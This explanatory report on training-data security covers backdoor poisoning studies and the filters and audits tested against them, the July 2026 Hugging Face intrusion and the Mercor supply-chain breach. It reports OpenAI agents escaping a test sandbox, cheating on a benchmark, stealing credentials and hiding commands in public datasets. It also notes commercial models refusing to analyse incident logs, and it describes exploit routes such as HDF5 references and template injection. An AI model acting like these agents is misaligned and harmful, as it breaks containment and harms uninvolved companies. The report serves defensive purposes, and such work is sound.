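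Because a larger dataset doesn't require more poisoned documents, the sample needed to find one grows in proportion to the dataset. If documents average 1,000 tokens, the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest models make up 260 million documents, and a 95% chance of finding at least one of the 250 poisoned documents requires reading about 3.1 million. Banerjee and Aarne also conclude that sampling and manual inspection get harder as training sets expand.

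Finding one poisoned document also leaves the other 249 in place. By reading alone, the employee would have to get through about 60% of the dataset to reduce the poisoned documents to 100, the number at which the attack failed in the experiments. In practice, engineers could use the first find to search all 10 million documents for the same odd phrase, or use the provenance records to pull everything from the same source. A company without those records could search only for the phrase, and an attacker can easily vary the surrounding text.

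Software can scan every document, so NSA recommends running anomaly detection before training. Wang and Luan describe it as a first line of defence that removes examples statistically different from the rest, such as those outside every large cluster of similar texts. The poison that Souly and colleagues used contained a long run of random tokens, which is highly anomalous, so a decent filter would probably have caught it. Their experiment measured how little poison is enough, not whether filters could find it.

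### Outnumbering the poison

NSA's guide, published five months before the 250-document study, recommends diluting poisoned data by adding clean data until it "outnumbers" the poison and the model "forgets" the bad examples, provided that these are few. In the study, the 13-billion-parameter models learned the backdoor even though their training data had more than 600,000 clean tokens for every poisoned one. Mixing in more clean data at random therefore does very little against a backdoor with a rare trigger, even when the bad examples are few.

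Clean data seems to help more when it comes last in training. A developer that has to use material of mixed quality could train on the least trusted part first and finish with data it has checked. This takes almost no extra effort, but the evidence for it is limited. Souly and colleagues' results on the order of fine-tuning data were inconsistent, and with very small amounts of poison, placing it early sometimes worked better for the attacker than placing it late.

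### Getting chosen for training

Anthropic's summary of the study responds to readers who find it alarming, arguing that attackers were already limited mainly by the difficulty of getting any particular text into a training set, and much less by how many examples they could write. An attacker who could guarantee that one web page would be included could always have made that page longer.

Graf and colleagues measured this difficulty for text that outsiders post in the comment sections of other people's websites. They simulated the whole process on archived pages and posted nothing to live sites. Of 181,857 pages from Common Crawl, a public web archive that supplies much of the text for language models, 3.4% had comment sections. About 72% of the inserted comments survived the step that extracts plain text from a page, and 5.5% of those then passed the filters that a leading open dataset uses.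 Together, these rates give a comment aimed at a random page a 0.13% chance of ending up in the training data. To place 250 documents, an attacker would have to try between 100,000 and a million pages. Graf and colleagues consider that feasible for an automated campaign, but it takes much more work than writing 250 documents. Poison in online advertisements failed completely because their text never reached the extracted pages.

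Most of the protection from the filters in this study came from the fact that they selected for well-written pages. They did not detect malicious text as such, and ordinary comments passed them at a rate of 7.2%, only slightly more often than the poisoned ones. Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Rewriting removed gibberish-style poison but preserved about two thirds of the planted claims.

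*Poison in the Pipeline* (Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator, 2025) gives the first-hand account of the DeepSeek R1 case, in which planted text reportedly reached the training data.

Anthropic also argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker must choose the text first and the developer can then inspect both the data and the finished model with whatever methods exist by that time. Developers have this advantage only if they keep the exact data they trained on, for instance as signed releases.

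### Phantom Transfer: poison with nothing odd in it

Most poison in the research literature contains something strange, such as a nonsense phrase or a harmful instruction. In *Phantom Transfer* (February 2026, later revised), Draganov, Dur and colleagues asked whether filters can stop poison that contains neither.

The Phantom Transfer experiments started with Alpaca, a public set of 52,000 instructions and answers for fine-tuning. A "teacher" model, either Google's Gemma-3-12B or OpenAI's GPT-4.1, wrote new answers that were short, correct-looking and subtly slanted in favour of Catholicism, Ronald Reagan, Stalin or the United Kingdom. The researchers then removed every answer with a visible connection to the favoured subject. In one dataset meant to promote Catholicism, the answer to a request for the capital of Spain is just "Madrid."

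They then fine-tuned four "student" models on these answers: GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, Gemma-3-12B and OLMo-2-13B, an open research model. They asked each student 50 questions such as "name your favourite country" and counted how often it named the target. Students trained on clean answers almost never named it, while those trained on Gemma-3's poisoned answers named it 51% of the time on average, with rates ranging from 2% for Stalin in OLMo-2 to 92% for Reagan in Gemma-3.

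Phantom Transfer builds on subliminal learning, an earlier finding that one model can pass a preference to another through unrelated text, such as lists of numbers. Subliminal learning almost disappeared when the two models came from different families, but Phantom Transfer worked across families, so a company can't protect itself by fine-tuning one firm's model on text from another's. The authors don't know the mechanism, but they suspect that models learn similar associations between subjects and turns of phrase during pretraining, and that the poisoned answers contain traces of these associations.

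### Eleven defences

Draganov and colleagues tried 11 ways of cleaning the data before training. They call some of these "oracle" defences because they used information that no real defender would have. The table shows how often the students still named the target, averaged over the four subjects, with Gemma-3 as the teacher.

| Defence | How it works | Students | Named the target |
|---|---|---|---|
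| None | | All four | 51% |
| Random removal | Deletes 10% of examples at random, as a control | All four | 56% |
| Word frequency | Deletes examples with words that are unusually common compared with normal Alpaca answers | All four | 52% |
| Word frequency, oracle | Compares with a clean version of the same dataset | All four | 53% |
| Model as judge | A language model looks for suspicious themes and deletes examples that match | All four | 53% |
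| Model as judge, oracle | The judge gets the target and a full explanation of the attack | All four | 48% |
| Paraphrasing | Another model rewrites every answer | All four | 36% |
| None | | GPT-4.1 mini | 63% |
| Activation clustering | Groups examples by a numerical summary of their meaning and deletes suspicious groups | GPT-4.1 mini | 50% |
| Spectral signatures | Deletes examples that stand out along the main direction of variation in those summaries | GPT-4.1 mini | 63% |
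| SPECTRE | A version of the same idea that outliers distort less | GPT-4.1 mini | 58% |
| Isolation forest | Deletes examples that are easy to separate from the rest | GPT-4.1 mini | 57% |
| Poison classifier, oracle | A small model trained on real samples of the poison deletes what it recognises | GPT-4.1 mini | 32% |

The figure was five points higher after random removal, which gives an idea of how much of the variation is noise. Only paraphrasing and the classifier clearly reduced the effect. Paraphrasing worked inconsistently. In GPT-4.1 mini, it cut the preference for Reagan from 76% to 24%, while the preference for the United Kingdom rose slightly. The classifier eliminated the preference for Stalin but left the other three between 34% and 56%, even though it had been trained on poisoned text for exactly these subjects.

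The word-frequency filters and the judges flagged at most 6% of the poisoned examples. The basic versions wrongly flagged 3.6% and 7.8% of clean data, so they did no better than chance.

The same tools handled cruder attacks well. Both basic filters caught every poisoned example in a published dataset where those examples contain the odd string "BadMagick". The oracle judge also caught every poisoned example in four other datasets, including two that hid a message in a code of innocent-looking answers. The word-frequency filter was less reliable and missed one of the attacks completely.

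Every example in the experiment's training set was apparently poisoned, which makes the test especially hard for some of these defences. Clustering, spectral signatures and isolation forests look for a minority that differs from the majority, and here there was no clean majority. This alone doesn't show that such methods can't find a small amount of subtle poison in an otherwise clean dataset.

Other evidence suggests that filters struggle there too. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes tests on a different attack, in which about 2% of the examples were poisoned and resembled ordinary contributions from the public. Most filter configurations found none of the poisoned examples. The best had an F1 score of 0.378 out of 1, a measure that combines the share of poison found with the share of alarms that were correct. NSA's guide had already warned, in its section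 on web data, of subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers but affect what a model learns.

### Why the percentage mattered here and the count did not

Draganov and colleagues also mixed poisoned and clean answers in different proportions. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples had about the same effect as one with 4,000 poisoned and 6,000 clean, so doubling the number of poisoned examples made little difference when they remained 40% of the total. Souly and colleagues had found instead that the outcome depended on the number of poisoned examples and hardly at all on their percentage.

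The paper doesn't explain the difference, but a plausible reason is that the two kinds of poison affect the model differently. The 250 documents taught it a separate rule about a phrase that occurs nowhere else, so adding clean text, which never contains the phrase, leaves the rule intact. Each Phantom Transfer answer shifts the model's general leanings a little, and each clean answer shifts them the other way, so the result depends on the proportion of poisoned answers rather than the size of the dataset.

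If this is right, NSA's advice to outnumber poisoned data with clean data should help against a diffuse slant but do little against a rare trigger. Draganov and colleagues confirm that mixing in clean data can weaken their attack, but point out that the defender needs a large supply of trusted data. A buyer who suspects one batch gains nothing by diluting it with more data from the same supplier.

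Phantom Transfer is mainly a supplier problem because it involves full poisoning of the training set. A contractor who delivers a complete fine-tuning set controls all of it, as does anyone who has broken into the contractor's systems, whereas nobody controls 40% of the public web. The 250-document attack is open to anyone whose text a developer might collect.

### Auditing the trained model

If inspecting the data fails, a developer can still examine the model. Draganov and colleagues tried three kinds of audit on student models with a hidden preference for Reagan, and used an unpoisoned Gemma-3 as the control.

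Petri, an automated tool in which one language model questions the model being tested and another scores the conversation, was not much use. On its scale of 0 to 10 for "needs attention", the poisoned models scored between 6.2 and 7.8 and the control scored 6.4. It worked better to ask the models direct questions, such as "What's your favorite thing?", and have GPT-5 judge the replies. GPT-5 flagged a problem in every evaluation of the poisoned models, compared with 30% for the control. But it identified a steered preference in at most 60% of evaluations for any model, and in none for OLMo-2. In the third audit, the researchers began a sentence, such as "My loyalty is to", and let the model finish it. This is possible only with open models, and the results were mixed.

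The team also built a conditional version, in which a student favours Catholicism mainly when the question mentions Reagan. Half of that dataset was clean. The preference survived the oracle judge and paraphrasing, and the audits did far worse than before. Direct questions raised suspicion in 20% of evaluations for GPT-4.1, 10% for GPT-4.1 mini and none for OLMo-2, compared with 10% for the control. The rate for Gemma-3 was still 80%, but the judge's explanations never mentioned Reagan or Catholicism for any model.

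Ordinary capability tests don't reliably reveal poisoned training data. Souly and colleagues found almost no difference between clean and backdoored Pythia on standard benchmarks, and Hu and colleagues report the same for their models. But the appendix of *Phantom Transfer* shows a large difference that the paper doesn't discuss. On MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, GPT-4.1 mini averaged 29% after training on Gemma-3's poisoned answers and 56% after training on clean answers from the same teacher. With GPT-4.1 as the teacher, the averages were 61% and 70%. A company buying a dataset would not have a clean version for comparison, and low scores have many innocent causes. Still, the company should reject the dataset if it sees a drop of that size, whatever the cause.

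Draganov and colleagues also note that they tested only datasets of short answers and one type of fine-tuning, and that they did not formally test whether human reviewers would notice something the software missed. The single control makes the audit figures hard to interpret for the three students other than Gemma-3.

### A procedure for fine-tuning data

Suppose a vendor offers the manufacturer 20,000 question-and-answer pairs, written by a language model, that would teach its assistant to reply more briefly. *Phantom Transfer* studies almost exactly this situation.

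The company should decide in advance who may supply fine-tuning data and give each supplier an account that can write only to its own folder. Engineers must keep each example's provenance record when they merge it into a larger set. Filters can't reliably pick out individual bad examples, so the company needs to be able to remove everything from one source at once.

Text written by a model should be listed in the AI bill of materials, like purchased software. The entry should name the model and version, who ran it, the full instructions it received and any later selection of its output. A dishonest vendor can lie about all of these. Where the data is easy to produce, the manufacturer would do better to write the instructions itself, run a model it has chosen and use the vendor only for questions. The chosen model may still have a slant of its own, but this removes one party who could have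 added one on purpose.

Limiting each supplier's share of the dataset also makes sense, because the slant depended on the percentage of poisoned data. No experiment has established a safe level, but the effect was still clearly present at 40%, so the limit should be well below that. The rest of the data has to come from independent sources, and two vendors who resell answers from the same model count as one. Such a limit does little against a rare trigger, because a few hundred poisoned examples fit under almost any cap.

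Filters are still worth running because they are quick and catch the crude poison a less skilled attacker would use. The manufacturer can run a word-frequency check and a model judge over all 20,000 pairs in an afternoon. If the false-alarm rates from the experiment applied, the frequency check would flag about 720 harmless examples and the model judge about 1,560. Losing these would do little damage, but a person should look at a sample of the flagged examples before deleting anything, since an unusual cluster from one supplier is a reason to question that supplier. A clean result rules out crude poison but not subtler poison.

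The audit should come before employees get access to the assistant. Engineers can train one version with the vendor's data and one without, then put the same few hundred questions to both. Some questions should cover subjects where a supplier has an interest, such as which make of bearing to order. The engineers should look for a consistent tilt towards one name, since two models trained on different data will always differ somewhat. The comparison takes little compute for small models. Each of the open student models in *Phantom Transfer* took about an hour to fine-tune on a single high-end graphics processor. With five suppliers, the company could leave out each one's data in turn.

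Even this comparison will miss a preference that appears only after an unknown trigger. Banerjee and Aarne consider data audits and model audits complementary but underdeveloped, and recommend that developers also monitor deployed models and block harmful actions as they happen. For the manufacturer, that means letting the assistant recommend a bearing but requiring a person to approve the order.

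The manufacturer cannot inspect the pretraining data of the model it downloaded. NSA advises buyers to ask developers for a formal certification that their training data contained no known compromised material, and for evidence that their filters work. Because the certification covers only known material, a developer can honestly sign it without having found the 250 poisoned documents. The certification still gives the buyer a named party to hold responsible and a reason to prefer developers who can describe where their data came from.

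## The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face through a malicious dataset

In July 2026, AI agents used a malicious dataset to break into Hugging Face, which runs the website where most developers share models and datasets. AI agents are language models that carry out a task by running commands on their own. Poisoned text harms a company through the model that learns from it, but this dataset did its damage much earlier, when a computer at Hugging Face opened it.

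Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, outlined the intrusion. A malicious dataset ran code on a worker, one of the machines that process uploads. The intruder then took control of the underlying computer, collected credentials and moved into several internal clusters (groups of computers managed as one system) over a weekend. Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 separate actions. It reported the intrusion to the police, but did not yet know which model had powered the AI agents involved or who had been running them.

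Eleven days later, Hugging Face published a much fuller reconstruction, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). By then the count was about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* notes that the agents spent only about two and a half of those days inside Hugging Face's systems.

### How a dataset preview let the agents in

Visitors to Hugging Face can preview the first rows of a dataset before downloading it. To produce the preview, worker processes automatically open files that strangers have uploaded. Any organisation that scans or converts outside data does the same, including the manufacturer with its quarantine machine.

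The agents first needed accounts with permission to upload. On 10 July, according to OpenAI's technical report, an agent found 14 users' credentials with that permission in a public dataset on the site. The next day an agent uploaded a dataset in HDF5, a common format for scientific measurements. An HDF5 file can refer to another file for some of its data, and this one pointed to files on the worker itself. The worker read those files and returned their contents, including credentials for Hugging Face's production systems, as if they were rows of data. The company restricted where datasets could point, but noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* explains that the restriction covered web addresses and not local files.

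The agents first ran code at Hugging Face later the same day, using a dataset's configuration file. Such files can contain templates with placeholders that software fills in when it reads the file. The template software, Jinja2, can also evaluate small expressions inside the placeholders. These expressions were not restricted, so one could run any command on the worker.

The disclosure of 16 July described the two flaws as a loader that ran remote code and a template injection. Later accounts from both companies replace the loader with the HDF5 trick, which runs no code. The correction affects the choice of defence, because a ban on executable loaders would not have stopped the credentials from leaking.

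### From one worker to the other clusters

The table combines OpenAI's technical report with the times in noze's summary and in Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026).

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | What made it possible |
|---|---|---|
| 11 July | Read a worker's settings through a dataset preview | The settings contained production credentials |
| 11 July, later | Ran commands on workers | Template expressions ran without restriction |
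| 19:53 | Took full control of a host computer and spread to 11 of them | Programs on a worker could obtain the host's own credentials |
| 19:59 | Read an internal database | The worker held a fixed database password |
| 20:23 | Read 136 production keys | A single stored object contained all of them |
| 21:23 | Joined the company's private network | One of the keys admitted new machines to it |
| 22:43 | Gained administrator rights in several clusters | A shared account had these rights by mistake |
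| 12 July | Added more machines to the private network, 181 in all, and reached the source code | The network key was reusable, and a stolen credential gave write access to the code |
| 13 July | Proposed a change to a private code repository and triggered its automated tests | The same write access |

The intrusion spread from the first compromised host to administrator rights in other clusters in less than three hours. OpenAI confirmed commands on 41 workers and full control of at least one host, while summaries of Hugging Face's timeline give a figure of 11 hosts.

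The agents took instructions from one another through Hugging Face's website. A program on each captured worker checked a public dataset for new commands every five seconds and uploaded the results there. This traffic looked ordinary to an observer of the network because Hugging Face's workers normally read and write datasets.

### What the agents reached and what they left alone

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's summary of the losses. The agents opened five customer datasets, whose names and files suggested a link to the test the agents were trying to pass, and read some operational records of searches. Hugging Face found no effect on any other customer's models or datasets.

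The internal losses were larger. OpenAI reports that its agents downloaded four private code repositories and obtained credentials for cloud services, the private network and the staff messaging system. Swarm traces' *Revealing the details of how OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face*, an outside investigation based on public traces, reports that agents also searched the company's Slack messages for information about their test. The agents read the internal database too, although noze reports that they never wrote to it and that network records rule out a bulk copy.

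The most important finding for people who download from Hugging Face is that nobody had tampered with the public models or the company's software. Hugging Face could check the software by comparing its published packages with their expected hashes. The proposed code change was closed without being merged, so it never took effect. Good defences don't fully explain this outcome, because the agents wanted the answers to a test and had little reason to alter a popular model. They had write access to source code, and an intruder with the same access could have tried to plant a backdoor.

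### The intruder's identity

On 21 July, OpenAI (2026) announced that its own models had carried out the intrusion during an internal test of their hacking ability. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research model that OpenAI never intended to release. They had escaped from an isolated test environment by exploiting flaws in the software that supplied it with program packages.

The two companies connected the intrusion to OpenAI by comparing credentials. After an unrelated alert on 19 July, OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files its agents had stored on an outside service. They contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of the same credentials during its clean-up. Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server in its evidence.

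The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to find and exploit software flaws, and they guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that most of them had already obtained the correct answers by cheating. They kept going because they believed the grading software would also check their method, but it didn't, so the intrusion gained them nothing. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part.

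OpenAI had switched off many of the safeguards that its public products use, so the incident doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with GPT-5.6. But criminals can also run models without safeguards. Fortune (2026) reports that the security company Sysdig documented ransomware operated entirely by an AI agent in July, and then found a version that targets trained models on company networks. Models are attractive targets for ransomware because they are expensive to train and their owners may have no backup. The manufacturer should keep a copy of each released model where no account on the training server can delete it.

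Hugging Face considered the weaknesses familiar and thought a capable human could have found them, according to techtrenches.dev's *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*. The agents added speed and scale, and *Swarm traces* counts 700 of them. A misconfigured account that a human intruder might have overlooked for months is much easier to find when hundreds of agents are trying every credential they come across.

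### Why opening a file can run code

Machine-learning tools blur the distinction between data, which a program reads, and code, which it runs, because datasets come in so many shapes. A dataset's author may supply a loading script, a small program that downloads the files, unpacks them and arranges them into examples. The script saves later users that work, but it runs with all the permissions of whoever loads the dataset. A configuration template is less obviously a program, yet it had the same effect at Hugging Face. In *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach*, techscoop concludes that file extensions are no guide to the risk. A company has to ask what its own software can be made to do with a file, even if the name ends in ".csv".

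Model files carry a similar risk. Many developers have saved their models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file is a list of steps for rebuilding an object, and a step can call any function the file's author chooses. A malicious file can start a hidden program on the user's computer and then load a working model, so the user has no reason to suspect anything. Python's documentation warns users to open only pickle files they trust.

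Scanners can search a pickle file for dangerous function calls without loading it. A scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions will miss any its developers didn't think of. Permitting only the few functions needed to rebuild arrays of numbers is safer, although it means rejecting some harmless files.

Safetensors, a format Hugging Face developed, removes the steps. The file begins with a short description of each array, giving its name, number type, dimensions and position in the file. The numbers follow, and the loading program just copies them into memory. The format has no way to call a function. Every position must also lie within the file, so a safetensors file can't point to a worker's passwords as the HDF5 dataset did. HDF5 also holds numbers, so checking that a format holds only numbers isn't enough to establish that it is safe.

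Storing weights in safetensors protects the computer that loads the model, but it can't make the model trustworthy, because a backdoored model's weights are ordinary numbers that load normally. Some models also come with their own Python code because standard software doesn't support their design. Running that code removes the protection, even if the weights are in safetensors.

In May 2026, attackers used such a script on Hugging Face. CipherWatch's *Fake OpenAI Repository on Hugging Face Reached #1 Trending* (2026) describes a repository that posed as an OpenAI privacy tool. Its loading script installed a program that steals passwords. The headline's figure of 244,000 affected users may be too high. If it is a download count, it includes people who never ran the script and possibly automated downloads by the attackers. The repository's place at the top of the trending list is evidence that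 popularity is a poor sign of safety. Anyone can open an account under any display name, so the manufacturer should reach a developer's repository through a link on the developer's own website, not through a search or a list of trending models.

### Accepting fewer formats

A company can start by refusing to run loading scripts and pickle files from outside, but this rule alone would not have prevented the use of either flaw in Hugging Face's later account. The agents needed only a numerical format that could refer to other files and a configuration file that could contain expressions. A stricter rule that allows only a short list of formats and disables every feature that evaluates an expression or follows a reference would have stopped both. The software would then treat a template in a configuration file as plain text and reject an HDF5 file that points outside itself.

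The strict rule burdens people whose data doesn't fit a standard format. Suppose the manufacturer's vibration recorders save their readings in a format that only the vendor's script can open. The manufacturer can run that script on an isolated machine, save the readings as a plain table and give its engineers only the table. It then has to store a second copy and repeat the conversion whenever new readings arrive. Engineers can automate the conversion for monthly retraining.

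Other users would lose more. Some loading scripts generate new examples during training or fetch only the needed part of a huge dataset, and a fixed table can do neither. A researcher who wants to try ten datasets in an afternoon would find converting them all tedious and might run the scripts on a laptop instead. The company should therefore have a conversion machine ready before it announces the ban, and make using it easier than running the scripts on a laptop.

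Converting the file removes only the code that would run when somebody opens it, so the table still needs the same poisoning checks as any other outside data.

### A worker with nothing to steal

Both flaws at Hugging Face were previously unknown, so no update could have fixed them. A company that opens strangers' files should assume that one of those files will eventually let an attacker take over the machine that opens it, and should set up its systems so that the attacker gains very little.

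Removing credentials from the worker is the most urgent change. Cutting the worker off from the internet would not have stopped the first leak, because the stolen settings leaked through the normal preview. If the worker had held no passwords or tokens, the same trick would have exposed only its program code and some system files, and the agents would have had no database password to use that evening.

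A worker needs no credentials if other machines transfer its files. One machine downloads the outside file and places it in the worker's input folder. The worker converts the file and writes the result to an output folder, and another machine collects it from there. The collecting machine must treat the result as outside data too, and accept it only if it matches the expected format.

The worker itself needs no network connection. A list of approved websites would have done little to protect Hugging Face, since the agents sent commands through the company's own datasets and through well-known public services that few firms block. With every outgoing connection closed, the agents could still have run a command through each uploaded file, but they couldn't have kept continuous control of a captured worker. Closing these connections makes the service slower and less convenient for users. Datasets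 that consist of web addresses, like the image lists described earlier, can't be previewed until the downloading machine has fetched the files.

In most clouds, any program on a machine can also request the machine's credentials from the metadata service, which has an internal address. The agents used this service to impersonate the host. According to noze, Hugging Face blocked workers from reaching it after the incident. The change takes little work, although engineers first have to find any legitimate program that depends on the service and give it its own credentials.

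Finally, the company should destroy the worker after each job and start a fresh one. Ordinary containers, in which most cloud programs run, share the host's operating system, and a container with too many rights can take over the host. A small virtual machine has its own operating system and is harder to escape. OpenAI moved its research workloads into such machines after the incident. Virtual machines start more slowly than containers and use more memory, but this hardly matters to a manufacturer that converts only a few hundred files a month.

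### Credentials that expire and do one thing

A standing credential works until somebody cancels it. Tailscale, which supplies Hugging Face's private network, argues that the 136 stored keys should not have been readable, and describes two alternatives. A vault can store the permanent key and issue only temporary ones, or a program can send its request through an intermediary that adds the credential, so the program never holds it. Tailscale sells a product of the second kind and so has an interest in the argument, but it is frank about its own part in the incident and admits that temporary credentials are "a lot of work to set up and maintain".

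Machines that run automated tests come and go, so Hugging Face had a reusable key that let each new one join the network. The agents used it to add 181 machines. A single-use key would have admitted at most one. The alternative is a machine identity, which needs no stored key. The cloud provider confirms that a machine is running a certain job, and the network admits it for the length of that job.

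Short credential lifetimes would have helped less against the rest of the intrusion. The agents went from controlling a host to obtaining the 136 keys in 30 minutes and reached the other clusters in under three hours, so a credential that expired after a day would have worked throughout. An intruder who still controls a machine can usually request a new credential when the old one expires. The agents also stole a signing key and used it to issue themselves valid short-lived tokens at will. Signing keys therefore belong in separate hardware or a service that signs on request and never releases the key.

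Narrow permissions stopped the agents where Hugging Face had applied them. OpenAI describes a GPT-5.6 agent that obtained temporary credentials for one host. The credentials let it read information about that host and its own worker, but the cluster denied its requests for stored secrets. Other OpenAI agents got much further with a credential for a shared connector that managed access to many clusters. A configuration error had placed the connector's account in the highest administrator group, and they used it to list about 54 clusters.

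Separating clusters therefore works only if the accounts that manage them are also separate. The manufacturer should give the cluster that opens outside files its own administrator account, with no rights over the training server, and ensure that no management tool has rights over both. Administrators will have more accounts to manage, and routine updates will take longer. They should also list every member of the top administrator group twice a year and remove any whose purpose nobody can explain. This check takes about an hour and would have exposed the connector.

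### Weekend alarms and a model for reading the logs

Hugging Face discovered the intrusion with the help of a language model that sorts security alerts and looks for connections among them. Several monitoring tools had picked up signs of trouble. Accounts differ on whether the system connected these signs in time, but noze and techtrenches.dev agree that it did not raise the alarm as it should have. The agents entered on a Saturday, and the last recorded action was on Monday afternoon, after the security team had cut their access.

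The company has since changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a member of staff within minutes on any day. It also closed both entry routes, rebuilt the captured machines, replaced the stolen credentials and tightened the rules on what may run in its clusters. An alarm when the agents took over the first host would have left half an hour to protect the 136 keys. Few people could wake up, understand the problem and act in that time, so the first response should be automatic. Isolation makes this practical. If a conversion worker is never supposed to open a network connection, software can shut it down at the first attempt, and a false alarm only means repeating one job. Small companies that can't afford staff on call every night can use this rule too.

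Once the agents were out of its systems, Hugging Face had to work out what they had taken. It first sent the logs to leading commercial models, which refused to analyze them because they were full of attack commands. According to noze, the models were Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable. Hugging Face then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, and ran it on its own computers. The analysis took hours instead of days, and Hugging Face could do it without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

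The agents also compressed and encrypted much of their traffic. A plain text search of the logs found only a quarter of the stolen secrets, and investigators found the rest after working out how to decode the messages. A company that replaced only the credentials it could see in its logs would have left most of the stolen ones in use. Replacing every credential that a captured machine could have read is safer, but it requires an up-to-date list of what each machine can read.

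Hugging Face advises other companies to choose and test a model for this work before they need it. A large model needs expensive hardware, which the manufacturer could rent if it has a contract and tested setup in place. It could also apply in advance to a programme that gives security staff access to models with fewer refusals. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to its programme after the intrusion. Using such a programme costs less, but the logs would go to an outside company, so the manufacturer should replace the credentials in them first.

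## The 2026 breach of Mercor, a supplier of training data

A company that trains models often buys data from outside firms or sends them its own, so it depends on their security too. Mercor, a startup in San Francisco, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta (Nolan, *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI*, 2026). In March 2026, an intruder got into Mercor's systems and downloaded data. The intrusion began with malicious versions of LiteLLM, a free software library that lets a program use models from many companies through one interface.

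### From a security scanner to a supplier's files

LiteLLM's developers were victims of an earlier attack on Trivy, a widely used tool that scans software for known flaws. SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces that attack to late February, when an autonomous AI agent stole an access token from Trivy's build system, the computers that automatically test and package new versions. Trivy's developer, Aqua Security, replaced its credentials on 1 March, but not all at once, so the intruder may have seen the new ones. On 19 March, the hacking group TeamPCP used the remaining access to release a malicious version of Trivy.

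LiteLLM's build system ran Trivy as a security check. In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026), LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, give three reasons why this was so damaging. The build system did not specify which version of Trivy to install, so it installed the malicious one. All the build steps shared one environment, so Trivy could read whatever the other steps could. That environment held permanent credentials for publishing LiteLLM on PyPI, the public index from which programmers install Python packages.

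On 24 March, the attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. LiteLLM's public source code did not contain the malicious code, so reviewing it would not have revealed the attack. The first version ran its hidden code when a program loaded the affected part of LiteLLM. The second, uploaded 13 minutes later, ran it whenever any Python program started on the computer. Many organisations had LiteLLM installed without having chosen it, because popular tools for building AI agents install it automatically.

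The hidden code collected passwords and keys for cloud services, databases, code repositories and AI providers, and sent them to the attackers. FutureSearch (2026) was the first to report the code to PyPI. According to SOCRadar, a programming mistake exposed the malware by making it start so many processes that computers ran out of memory. Without it, the theft could have continued for much longer.

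Mercor (2026) confirmed that the malicious LiteLLM release had affected it. The company has not published how the intruder got from stolen credentials to its files, but SANS Internet Storm Center (2026) relays a report that the intruder used a credential for Tailscale, the private-network product that Hugging Face also uses.

### Conflicting dates and times

The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) and SecurityWeek's *Mercor Hit by LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* both date the malicious LiteLLM release to 27 March. LiteLLM's developers and FutureSearch give the correct date, 24 March. The error probably comes from the same group's attack on Telnyx, another Python package, which Datadog Security Labs dates to 27 March.

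Accounts also differ on how long the bad versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) gives about 40 minutes, and most press reports repeat this. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, with more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more credible because, at the usual rate it reports of roughly 1,700 installations a minute, 40 minutes would have produced only about 68,000 downloads, even if every installation had fetched the newest version. PyPI also received its first report of the problem 79 minutes after the upload.

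eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations* (2026) cites a Google investigation that found a window of more than six hours for affected installations. A company that checks its own records should search the whole day.

### What Mercor confirmed and what others claimed

Lapsus$, a gang that steals data and demands money for it, advertised Mercor's files on its website. The table compares the gang's claims and those in the first lawsuit with what Mercor has confirmed.

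| | Confirmed by Mercor | Claimed by others |
|---|---|---|
| Amount taken | No figure | About four terabytes (Lapsus$) |
| Contractors' data | Sensitive information on a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | More than 40,000 people affected (lawsuit) |
| Clients' data | "Very limited" impact | Proprietary information (Lapsus$) |
| Internal systems | An intruder had access to some of them | 939 gigabytes of source code, a 211-gigabyte user database, keys and network data (Lapsus$) |

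The rest of the claimed four terabytes consisted of video interviews and identity documents. The Next Web writes that Mercor found four terabytes exposed, but attributes the breakdown to court filings and the hackers. The Record reported that Lapsus$ claimed only "hundreds of gigabytes". The gang published samples, including what looked like Slack messages and videos of contractors, so it probably had some real data, but the samples can't establish how much.

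The two estimates of affected people may be compatible, because 40,000 is less than 1% of five million, and a company could fairly call that share a very limited subset.

Mercor's claim to have stopped the intrusion quickly is harder to accept. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026) dates the intruder's access to 24–30 March, and Lapsus$ apparently listed the company on its site on 30 March. The notice also mistakenly describes LiteLLM as a code scanning tool, a description that fits Trivy.

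### Clients, lawsuits and a longer list of victims

Meta paused its work with Mercor within days. OpenAI kept its projects running but investigated whether the breach had exposed its training data, according to TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026). Meta later ended the relationship after a security review, according to Teiss' *AI recruitment startup Mercor says March data breach exposed client information*. This is hard to reconcile with Mercor's statement on 25 June that "all frontier labs" had increased their work with it. Mercor may not count Meta as a frontier lab, or Meta may have announced its exit after that statement.

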